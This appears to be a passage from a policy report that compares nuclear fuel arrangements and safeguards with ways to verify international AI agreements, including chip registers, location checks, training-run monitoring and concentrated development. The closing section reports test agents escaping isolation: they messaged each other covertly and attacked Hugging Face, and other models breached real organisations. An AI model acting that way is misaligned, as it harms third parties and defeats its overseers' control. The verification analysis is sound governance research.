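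The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 to get American cooperation. Its agreement entitles it to ask for new terms if Washington gives another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons a better deal. Saudi Arabia refused such limits for more than a decade and obtained a route to enrichment, which gives other states less reason to accept strict conditions early.

### Shared plants and guaranteed fuel

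Since the 1970s governments have sought a compromise between letting countries build their own enrichment plants and denying them the technology, either by sharing plants or by guaranteeing fuel supplies. Urenco is the most successful example of shared ownership. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded it under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, and it now runs enrichment plants in all three countries and the United States. A committee of the three governments oversees it, and none of them can redirect the company without the others knowing.

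Urenco was also the source of the worst leak of centrifuge technology. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. They helped Pakistan build its bomb, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Joint ownership restrained the three governments, but it did not stop Khan from copying the designs. An AI laboratory owned by several states would face the same risk of someone on its staff or at a contractor copying its model weights.

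The French-led Eurodif consortium went wrong in a different way. In the 1970s the shah's government bought an indirect stake of about 10 percent in the consortium's enrichment plant and lent $1 billion towards building it. After the 1979 revolution Iran's new government cancelled its contracts, the two countries quarrelled for years over the money, and Iran never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that a share in a foreign plant is worth little when relations break down. Their account is too one-sided, because Iran also broke the contracts.

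In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers guarantee reactor fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted the NSG to refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant, while existing owners would keep theirs. Goodman writes that some governments suspected the proposal was an attempt to take away their rights. The NSG eventually rejected a flat ban and in 2011 adopted the criteria that the Saudi agreement now departs from.

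In 2005, a group of international experts convened by the IAEA reported on alternatives to national nuclear fuel plants. The group, chaired by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards at the agency, judged each option mainly by how well it prevented proliferation and assured supply. Its suggestions included stronger commercial contracts, supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, turning existing national plants into multinational ones, and building new multinational plants jointly. The experts treated participation as voluntary. They also recognised that the commercial fuel market already worked well, which made it hard to explain what most states would gain by taking part.

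The clearest result of that debate is the IAEA's fuel bank at Oskemen in Kazakhstan. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, and suppliers delivered the uranium in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. A state with a good safeguards record can buy from the bank if politics interrupts its normal supply. Buyers do not have to give up enrichment, because developing countries would not have accepted that condition.

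The bank has two limits that matter for any guarantee of AI access. It is small compared with the world's more than 400 power reactors, so it could help one or two states in trouble but could not make up for a general embargo. The uranium must also be made into fuel rods for the buyer's particular reactor, so a government could have its uranium and still have to wait for a company in another country to make the fuel.

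Very few states have given up their right to make nuclear fuel in return for guarantees or cooperation. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, counts Taiwan as the second, after the Emirates, to accept an American agreement that forbids making it. Taiwan depended on Washington for its security and had once been caught pursuing a bomb, and the Emirates wanted reactors quickly. The American government did not always defend these terms. Cleary reports that almost as soon as news of the Taiwan agreement got out, a senior State Department official said she disliked the name "gold standard" for them. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* contrasts the Emirati ban with a deal a year earlier that exempted India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules.

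A state that buys nuclear fuel on a working market already has most of what a supply guarantee offers. If it gave up enrichment in return for the guarantee, it would lose an option that might become valuable and something to bargain with, and the guarantee might fail in the political crisis it was designed for. Refusing is therefore the sensible choice for most governments, even those with no wish to enrich.

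Yet most of the 31 countries with nuclear power don't enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, because buying fuel is cheaper and the supply has been reliable. They have kept the right to do both. Governments with reliable access to AI might likewise choose not to build frontier clusters, as long as nobody makes them sign away the option. The South Korean case suggests that this approach has a limit, because a state that becomes a major producer will eventually ask for the option back.

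## Whether a national AI cluster can be inspected

Governments that refuse to give up the option of having a large AI cluster might still let inspectors into one. The inspectors would have to establish where the chips are, whether a prohibited training run is under way, and whether the cluster is running the models that testers approved. Inspectors at Tokai needed more than a decade to learn to track plutonium through a working plant, and research on AI inspection is only a few years old.

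Two reports describe most of the proposed methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sorts the methods into six groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), gives time estimates for its methods. Both reports consider a government determined to cheat, and Scher and Thiergart assume it might spend billions of dollars doing so.

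In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the owner of a large cluster declares which chips it has and what it did with them, including the code, the data and the resulting weights, using technology that hides the details from inspectors. Inspectors then check that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. A cheat needs only one gap, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

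The paper groups the methods into six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could support all four checks by itself, so the others would serve as backup if one failed.

### Where the chips are

The simplest method is a register in which states list their data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors visit to compare serial numbers with the list, and cameras and monitored exits show whether anyone moves chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could set up the register and the visits in under a year. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so officials could track new chips from the production line. Finding the millions already sold would be harder.

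Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the chips registered at a 100,000-chip site were missing, a random sample of 299 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time. If 10 percent were missing, a sample of 29 would be enough.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods that could help the United States enforce its export rules within about a year. They consider on-site inspection highly effective but expensive, and would save it for risky exports. Video inspection costs less, but they rate it only moderately effective. A newer idea is to pick a chip at random and require its owner to deliver it to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would cause the owner little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056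 GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip must be within 100 kilometres of the server. This is precise enough to identify a region or a country, but not a building.

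Researchers have tried a basic version of this method on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and nobody knows whether the keys in today's chips are safe from a capable government. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version of this method would take two to four years.

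In 2026, companies and legislators made more progress on verifying chip locations than on anything else inspectors would need. The White House had endorsed location verification in July 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips.

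The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require some form of location check for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, that version does not require manufacturers to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and it accepts existing business practices as safeguards. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. In November the Senate was considering including the bill in the annual defence budget law.

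Nvidia's position on the bill is unclear. An industry association it belongs to called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied his account.

These tools help enforce American export law, so their reports go to Washington rather than to an international inspectorate. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement would still be a useful trial for a later treaty, because treaty inspectors would need much the same checks.

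Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute threshold falls. Satellites can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, but smaller sites look much like other buildings. If a government is actively hiding a site, inspectors can't rule out one with up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

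Koopmanschap and Barten also report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and they expect further work to leave about a million unexplained. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that checks on declared chips cannot rule out research in small secret data centres but can keep forbidden methods off the largest clusters.

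The risk of hidden sites is a weaker argument against meeting national demands than it seems. A sovereign cluster announced by a minister and funded by parliament is among the easiest to find. Refusing to supply it would not reveal a secret one, although engineers at lawful clusters do gain skills that a secret project would need. The Iranian case suggests that inspectors should ask for the right to visit undeclared sites as part of any deal over a declared cluster.

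### Whether a prohibited training run is under way

Training a model and answering users' queries use the same basic arithmetic, so an inspector can't tell them apart by looking at a rack of chips. Baker and colleagues propose three technical ways to find out what the chips are doing.

One method is to make the chips keep records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could produce a signed certificate of each job, stating which code and data went into a model. This would give inspectors the clearest view, because with the other two methods they have to infer from outside what the chips are doing. This method also depends most on the chips' own security. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such features as mixed at best. Many flaws in a finished chip are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost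 $120 billion.

Another approach is to attach separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors compare with what the declared work should have produced. These devices could be added to existing clusters, but engineers would have to redesign hardware next to the chips to capture all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes recording data at the link between the data centre and the outside world. That link is much easier to monitor than thousands of chips, but less of the cluster's work passes through it.

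The third combines power sensors with repeat calculations:

1. The owner saves snapshots of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data that led from each snapshot to the next.
2. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random.
3. A small cluster that both sides trust repeats the chosen intervals and checks that it gets roughly the same results.
4. Sensors at the main cluster record how much power the chips used, which gives an estimate of their total work.
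5. Inspectors subtract the declared work from the total and ask whether the remainder is large enough for a prohibited run.

The regime needs few repetitions. If 5 percent of the declared intervals were false, repeating 59 chosen at random would find at least one false interval 95 percent of the time. But repetition can show only that the declared work took place, so the regime also needs the subtraction in the last step, the AI equivalent of the plutonium balance at Rokkasho.

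At the useful speed assumed in the breakout estimates, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year, so a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP would use 8 percent of its annual compute. To detect that run as reliably as in the Rokkasho calculation (a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 95 percent chance of detection), inspectors would need yearly accounts with a standard error of about 2.4 percent. Detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium at Rokkasho would require a standard error of 0.04 percent, so AI accounting could be about sixty times less precise and still work at this threshold. If the threshold fell to 10^25 FLOP, the permitted error would fall to 0.24 percent.

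Even 2.4 percent would be difficult. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Even with an honest owner, there could be a 50 percent gap until inspectors learned how the owner's software behaves. Baker and colleagues say that keeping errors small might require a sensor for every chip, which means millions of devices. A sensor for each rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

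Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler approach, making the cluster physically bad at large training runs. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering text queries works with a few dozen others and sends out little more than text. Engineers could divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. Inspectors would check the cables and switches, and cameras would show whether anyone changed them. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and most of the equipment already exists. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take less than a year. The slow links would hamper some lawful services, such as generating video, and better methods of training over slow links could make the approach obsolete.

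Many sovereign clusters exist mainly to answer queries, so limiting link speeds would hardly affect their owners' work. If the half of an EU gigafactory that runs models had slow links, only the training half could be used for a prohibited run, which would double the breakout time.

Inspectors could also read the owner's code once, record how much power the chips draw while doing approved work, and afterwards check only that the power pattern stays the same. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is less than two years away. In an emergency, inspectors could have the chips switched off and confirm from the power supply that they stay off.

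### How early the warning comes

Inspection is useful only if it catches a prohibited run before the run ends. The table assumes that inspectors visit without notice, with a 1 in 30 chance each day, and recognise the run as soon as they arrive. The last column counts only visits that leave the other governments at least two weeks to respond.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Chance of a visit during the run | Chance with two weeks left |
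|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 95 percent | 92 percent |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 63 percent | 40 percent |
| 250,000 | 12 days | 33 percent | none |

Monthly visits would be enough for the first phase of a medium gigafactory, which has 25,000 chips, but not for an expanded large gigafactory. At the first stage of Stargate UAE, even an inspector who arrived on the first day would leave other governments less than two weeks to act. Sites of that size need resident inspectors or instruments that report continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough kind of audit, which includes surprise visits, hardware tests and constant monitoring, is not yet feasible.

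These figures are optimistic, because an inspector who sees busy chips will need time to find out what they are doing. But a fast run has to take over most of the cluster, so it stands out in power records and to customers.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Suppose an agreement lets a state deploy a powerful model only after outside experts have tested it for dangerous abilities. Inspectors must then know that the experts tested the model the state deployed and that the cluster is still running that model.

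Both steps could use Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that seals off part of a chip. The developer supplies its weights and the testers supply their questions, both encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a program both sides have approved. The program runs the test and issues a signed result, such as pass or fail, without revealing either side's material to the other. When the model goes into service, the chips would again prove which weights and code they had loaded, and inspectors could repeat a random sample of its answers on their own machines. This last check is inexact because a language model can give slightly different outputs to the same question.

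Scher and Thiergart think the basic problem is nearly solved in theory. AISI has run a limited pilot of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But current hardware may not withstand an attack by a government, and the proof covers only the copies of the model that inspectors know about.

The tests may be a bigger obstacle. Experts don't yet know how to bring out everything a model can do, so inspectors could prove that a cluster runs the model that passed and still be wrong about its dangers. Inspectors could also review the logged training data, which would show whether developers had used forbidden material. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests this for rules that limit AI-generated training data, but finds that an agreement may struggle to define what counts as a forbidden improvement.

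### What people can reveal

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Under a formal scheme, employees could see some of their employer's declarations and would meet inspectors regularly and in private. Each would then know enough to spot a false declaration and have a safe way to report it. They could also expose attempts to tamper with the technical checks.

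In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill along these lines, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, and sent it to the House of Representatives. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, protect them from dismissal, and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill does not cover prohibited training, but an agreement on training could copy its rewards and protections.

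The method would probably work less well at a sovereign cluster than at an American company. National teams can be smaller, and some members will be officials or contractors with security clearances, whose government might treat reporting to foreign inspectors as espionage. As AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a project is doing.

National intelligence agencies can gather information about a cluster without its owner's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. A government without a strong intelligence service would have to rely on a country that has one. For most buyers of American chips, that would be the United States.

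### How ready the methods are

The estimates in the table are Scher and Thiergart's from November 2024, except where another source is named.

| Method | Feasibility and time needed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | High, under a year | Malaysia is planning one for US-controlled chips |
| Inspectors counting chips | High, under a year | An established tool of US export control, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
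| Timed signals for location | High, 2 to 4 years | H100 prototype, and Nvidia is extending its own tracking tool |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High, under a year | Proposed |
| Power patterns, after one look at the code | High, under 2 years | Proposed |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Proposed |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Early research |
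| Whistleblower schemes | Ready, according to Baker and colleagues | US bill on smuggling passed the Senate |

In the two years since these estimates, governments could have got several of the quicker methods working, but only the ones that serve export control have advanced much. The estimates are evidently of how long the work would take once it was funded. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure processors of this kind, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud alone has a budget of $3.54 billion. Japan, by contrast, paid for much of the research on inspecting Rokkasho because it wanted the plant.

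The inspection methods that are ready to use also tend to be the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often replace technology, since inspectors who may walk through the building and read the code don't need secure processors. A government that regards its code as a state secret can therefore be inspected now mainly by the methods it would find least acceptable. Timed signals and slow links are the main exceptions, because neither reveals what a model contains.

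### Chips, weights and plutonium

The nuclear comparison works well for chips and badly for weights.

| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors account for it | By measuring mass, with an error of about 1 percent at a reprocessing plant | By counting numbered items | No reliable way to count copies |
| Does taking some leave a gap? | Yes, but measurement error can hide it | Yes | No, the original stays where it was |
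| Amount that matters | 8 kg | Thousands of chips at today's thresholds | One copy |
| Time from diversion to danger | One to three weeks to make bomb parts | Days to years, depending on the number | Almost none |
| Permitted and prohibited use | The metal has to leave the declared process | The same chips in the same room do both | The same file does both |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They don't stick to pipes, dissolve in waste or decay, and a missing one leaves an empty slot. A small loss also matters less. At Rokkasho's full capacity, 1 percent of a year's plutonium is enough for eight bombs. If 1 percent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site disappeared, the thief would have 1,000 chips and need almost eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP with them. A lower limit on training compute would remove much of this advantage. The strictest of the agreements that Koopmanschap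 and Barten compare bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the same 1,000 chips could reach that limit in 29 days.

But inspectors learn less from a correct count of chips than from a correct count of plutonium. If all the plutonium is in its recorded location, nobody is making a bomb from it, whereas chips can train a prohibited model without the owner moving them or changing the building. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at enrichment plants, but they can sample the uranium and measure how enriched it is. There is no equally simple way to measure what a chip has been computing.

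Model weights cannot be accounted for like nuclear material, because copying them takes nothing from the original and the owner's records would still balance after a theft. Baker and colleagues chose to account for compute partly because stored data takes up so little space. To control where weights can go, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them inside one data centre through strong security and close monitoring of the site. Recording all traffic on the data centre's outside link, as the ICML paper proposes, would support this. These measures work only until a copy escapes. An inspectorate that found one stray copy could not know whether there were others, whereas recovering all of a stolen 8 kg of plutonium would end the search.

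Inspection of a national cluster can therefore give real assurance about new training runs, but much less about models that already exist. Baker and colleagues accept a related limit, as they doubt that any regime can block a given capability indefinitely while chips and methods improve. They think the purpose of a regime is to monitor the frontier while others prepare defences.

### Transparency and security

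In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons, when an arms race costs both sides money and often leaves neither better off. They argued that inspection has to show enough to prove compliance without showing so much that it helps an enemy. If the rival needs more access to be reassured than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both governments want one.

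In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to verify compliance can also reveal enough to threaten the inspected state's security. They found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the United States and the Soviet Union. Iraq, for example, had good reason to fear that what inspectors learned about its weapons would also help its enemies plan attacks. Coe and Vaynman estimate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

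AI sharpens the conflict in one respect, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model itself, which isn't a risk when inspecting missiles. Cluster locations are less sensitive than weights, but may be more sensitive than Baker and colleagues suggest when they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The Emirates, whose campus near Abu Dhabi Iran has named as a target, won't want a precise list of their clusters to circulate.

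Privacy-preserving checks are meant to avoid the conflict by giving the inspector an answer without the evidence behind it. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, or about 4 trillion bits at 8 bits each. A daily pass or fail result releases only 365 bits a year, so nobody could rebuild the model from the results. If the sealed hardware works as intended, a state could prove a lot to inspectors while revealing very little.

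It is uncertain whether this technology works. The owner must trust that the inspectors' equipment isn't being used to spy, and the inspectors must trust that the owner's chips report accurately. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Most computer security also assumes that at least one party is honest, but here the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all be working for the same government. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple devices with published designs, identical for every country, so that both sides can take apart randomly chosen ones. These precautions could work, but they would expose some of the manufacturer's secrets instead of the developer's.

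When an account doesn't balance, a sealed check's "fail" result also doesn't show whether the cause is cheating or badly understood software. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more access or a temporary shutdown. At Tokai, explaining innocent discrepancies took years and large sums. The owner of an AI cluster would be opening its code just when relations were worst. Privacy-preserving checks therefore narrow the gap that Coe and Vaynman describe but don't close it.

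### Would buyers of sovereign AI accept it?

Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze disputes over sovereignty, but they warn that these may block an agreement before any technical limit does. The governments that most want sovereign AI have less to hide than the countries leading in AI. Many national models, including A.X K1, are open-weight, so anyone can already download the weights an inspector might steal. The problem Coe and Vaynman describe is most severe for the United States and China, whose best models are closed, and milder for South Korea, Switzerland or Singapore.

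Secrecy would matter more to these governments if their clusters also held patient records, tax files or defence work. A foreign company running closed models on a national cluster would also have secrets to protect, as OpenAI will at Stargate UAE. Slow links and timed signals would suit such sites because they reveal nothing about the data.

Some governments already tolerate part of what inspection would need. The Emirates host a US export control officer. The EU plans to supervise its gigafactories, although this is oversight by members of the same union. Some overseas cloud providers will have to use Nvidia's tracking tool if they want to keep buying its chips, but a provider with no other supplier would not be accepting this willingly. These cases concern customers and locations, so they don't show that a government would let outsiders check what its chips compute.

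The clearest conflict between inspection and sovereignty is over who controls the chips. Baker and colleagues describe chips that refuse to run without a periodic licence, and Foster plans to propose a US law next year that would require one for advanced processors. Such chips would give inspectors strong assurance even about a hidden site. They would also let whoever issues the licences shut them down, a power that sovereign AI is meant to deny foreign governments. After Washington cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, few governments would give it another way to cut off their AI.

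Baker and colleagues offer two ways around this. Any shutdown could require approval from several parties, or the owner could issue its own licences while inspectors watched without a veto. The second option is much more compatible with sovereignty, because it warns other governments of a violation and leaves the response to them. But a warning alone would not stop a 12-day run.

A buyer could more easily trust inspectors from an international body than from the US Commerce Department, but such a body would take longer to set up and would lack an intelligence service. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Buyers would also ask whether the same checks applied in Memphis and Abilene, where the largest clusters are. If they did not, inspection would look like a condition that the leading countries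 impose on everyone else, which is how many developing countries already see the restrictions on uranium enrichment.

Governments buying chips are most likely to accept sensors and link limits before the chips arrive, while they still need an export licence. Installing these measures also costs less during construction than afterwards, as the late changes at Rokkasho showed. The EU can still include them from the start in its gigafactories, because it has not yet chosen who will build them.

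## Concentrated development with guaranteed access

Inspectors could check the chips at a national cluster fairly well, but they can't count copies of a model. The largest clusters could also finish a prohibited training run before other governments had time to respond. Developing the most capable models at only a few sites, and guaranteeing other states the right to use them, would reduce both problems.

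### The case for few sites

An inspectorate with five sites to watch could post staff permanently at all of them. Keeping one inspector on duty through three daily shifts, as at Tokai, would take 15 inspectors a day for five sites and 150 for fifty. Resident inspectors would see even the fastest runs start.

The weights would also stay in a few places. A hospital that uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, so a thief who broke into the hospital would not get the model. If the developer found a dangerous flaw, it could repair or withdraw the model for all users at once, which nobody can do with downloaded copies.

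Guaranteed access to a model developed elsewhere could give governments a better model than they could train themselves, and spare them an expense few can afford. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) expects that if trends continue, the largest training run of 2030 could reach 10^29 FLOP, which would require a 5-gigawatt data centre and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

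He also thinks AI hardware is easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. His argument assumes that compute continues to drive progress, and he accepts that it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to train well across scattered sites. Training has become more efficient since he wrote, which is a reason to take his warning seriously.

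### Who may train, who holds the chips and who can cut off access

Belfield proposes three international institutions that governments could build in stages. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier training, monitor whether states applied them, and promote research and access, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. To enforce these standards, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large numbers of the newest chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, and would resume sales once the state complied. Belfield expects this to work quickly because chips go out of date too fast to stockpile. Only the few places that dominate the supply chain would have to take part, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

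These two institutions would not concentrate development, because any compliant state could import the chips and train a frontier model. Together they amount to verified national capability, with a ban on chip exports to states that refuse oversight.

His third institution, a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies, would concentrate development. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a joint cluster in the United States and train a frontier model there as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project, until it moved on to the next generation. Private and national developers would then fall behind the frontier without any law forbidding them to train models.

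The project could give member states online access to the model from its own servers, or send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each state, which would adapt the model and offer access at home. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to monitor the license holders to ensure they did not copy the model or train it further for dangerous uses. Belfield expects the US government to be the main decision-maker. Allies could raise concerns or withdraw, but would not have a vote.

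*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is stricter because it would stop frontier development everywhere. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Training South Korea's A.X K1, which took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal. Training Singapore's 7-billion-weight SEA-LION model, which took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, would need approval from both countries' inspectors.

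The draft is equally strict about chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Their governments would update a register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips, and accept inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If inspectors could not confirm what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The agreement's governing council might also get the power to disable chips remotely. The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Running at half their 8-bit peak, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

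The council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical staff. Surprise inspections would also need both countries' consent, so each could block an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same training limits but has a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, the other ten members would be elected by region, and a majority of the council could order an inspection.

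Under the Scher agreement, members could keep using existing models and buying supervised chips. Non-members could not buy chips. They could at first rent chips in member states, but the coalition could also ban rentals and access to models over the internet. The agreement would therefore concentrate control over AI in two governments, while frontier development waits until researchers can make it safe.

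The third design is modelled on Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which used America's nuclear lead to make commitments about peaceful use. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use measures such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. Each member could still have its own frontier developers, so this design is looser than Belfield's partnership and concentrates development in a group of countries instead of a single project.

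| Design | Who may train at the frontier | Who holds the chips | What other states receive | Who can cut them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Developers in any compliant state | Compliant states and their companies | Chips, and help with skills and computing | The exporting members |
| Belfield's allied project | The project, perhaps alone | The project first, licensed buyers later | Online access, or weights held by a licensed body | In practice the US government |
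| Scher and colleagues | Nobody above 10^24 FLOP | Existing owners, at monitored sites | Existing models and supervised chips | The United States and China together |
| O'Keefe | Regulated developers in member states | Member states and their companies | A share of the benefits of safe systems | The members, through export controls |

### What access could consist of

None of these designs specifies exactly what a state outside the leading group could demand. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford working paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), comes closer. It divides benefit-sharing into redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It also covers what countries in the Global Majority, roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America, need before they can use what they receive. A ministry without reliable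 electricity or staff who know how to use a model would benefit little from free access to it.

These benefits differ in how easily a supplier could take them back. A supplier could end online access within hours, as Washington did in June 2026, but it cannot take back money it has already paid or skills that engineers have already learned. A share of AI revenue would therefore be more secure than a right to use the model, but it would not give a country the model's help in finding security flaws in its power grid. Technology transfer is the hardest benefit to take back, so it conflicts most with the goal of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading.

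A supplier can also offer finished products instead of models. CNAS (2025) advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute. This could work for farming advice or medical records, since few governments care which model these products use. But CNAS also wanted safeguards on Gulf data centres to ensure that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia did not overtake the US in compute. A government that knows its access is meant to preserve the US lead has a reason to keep looking for an alternative.

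### Does concentration make development safer?

Frontier AI development was already concentrated in 2026, yet the leading laboratories lost control of their agents several times. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

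Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models, one of them unreleased, entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

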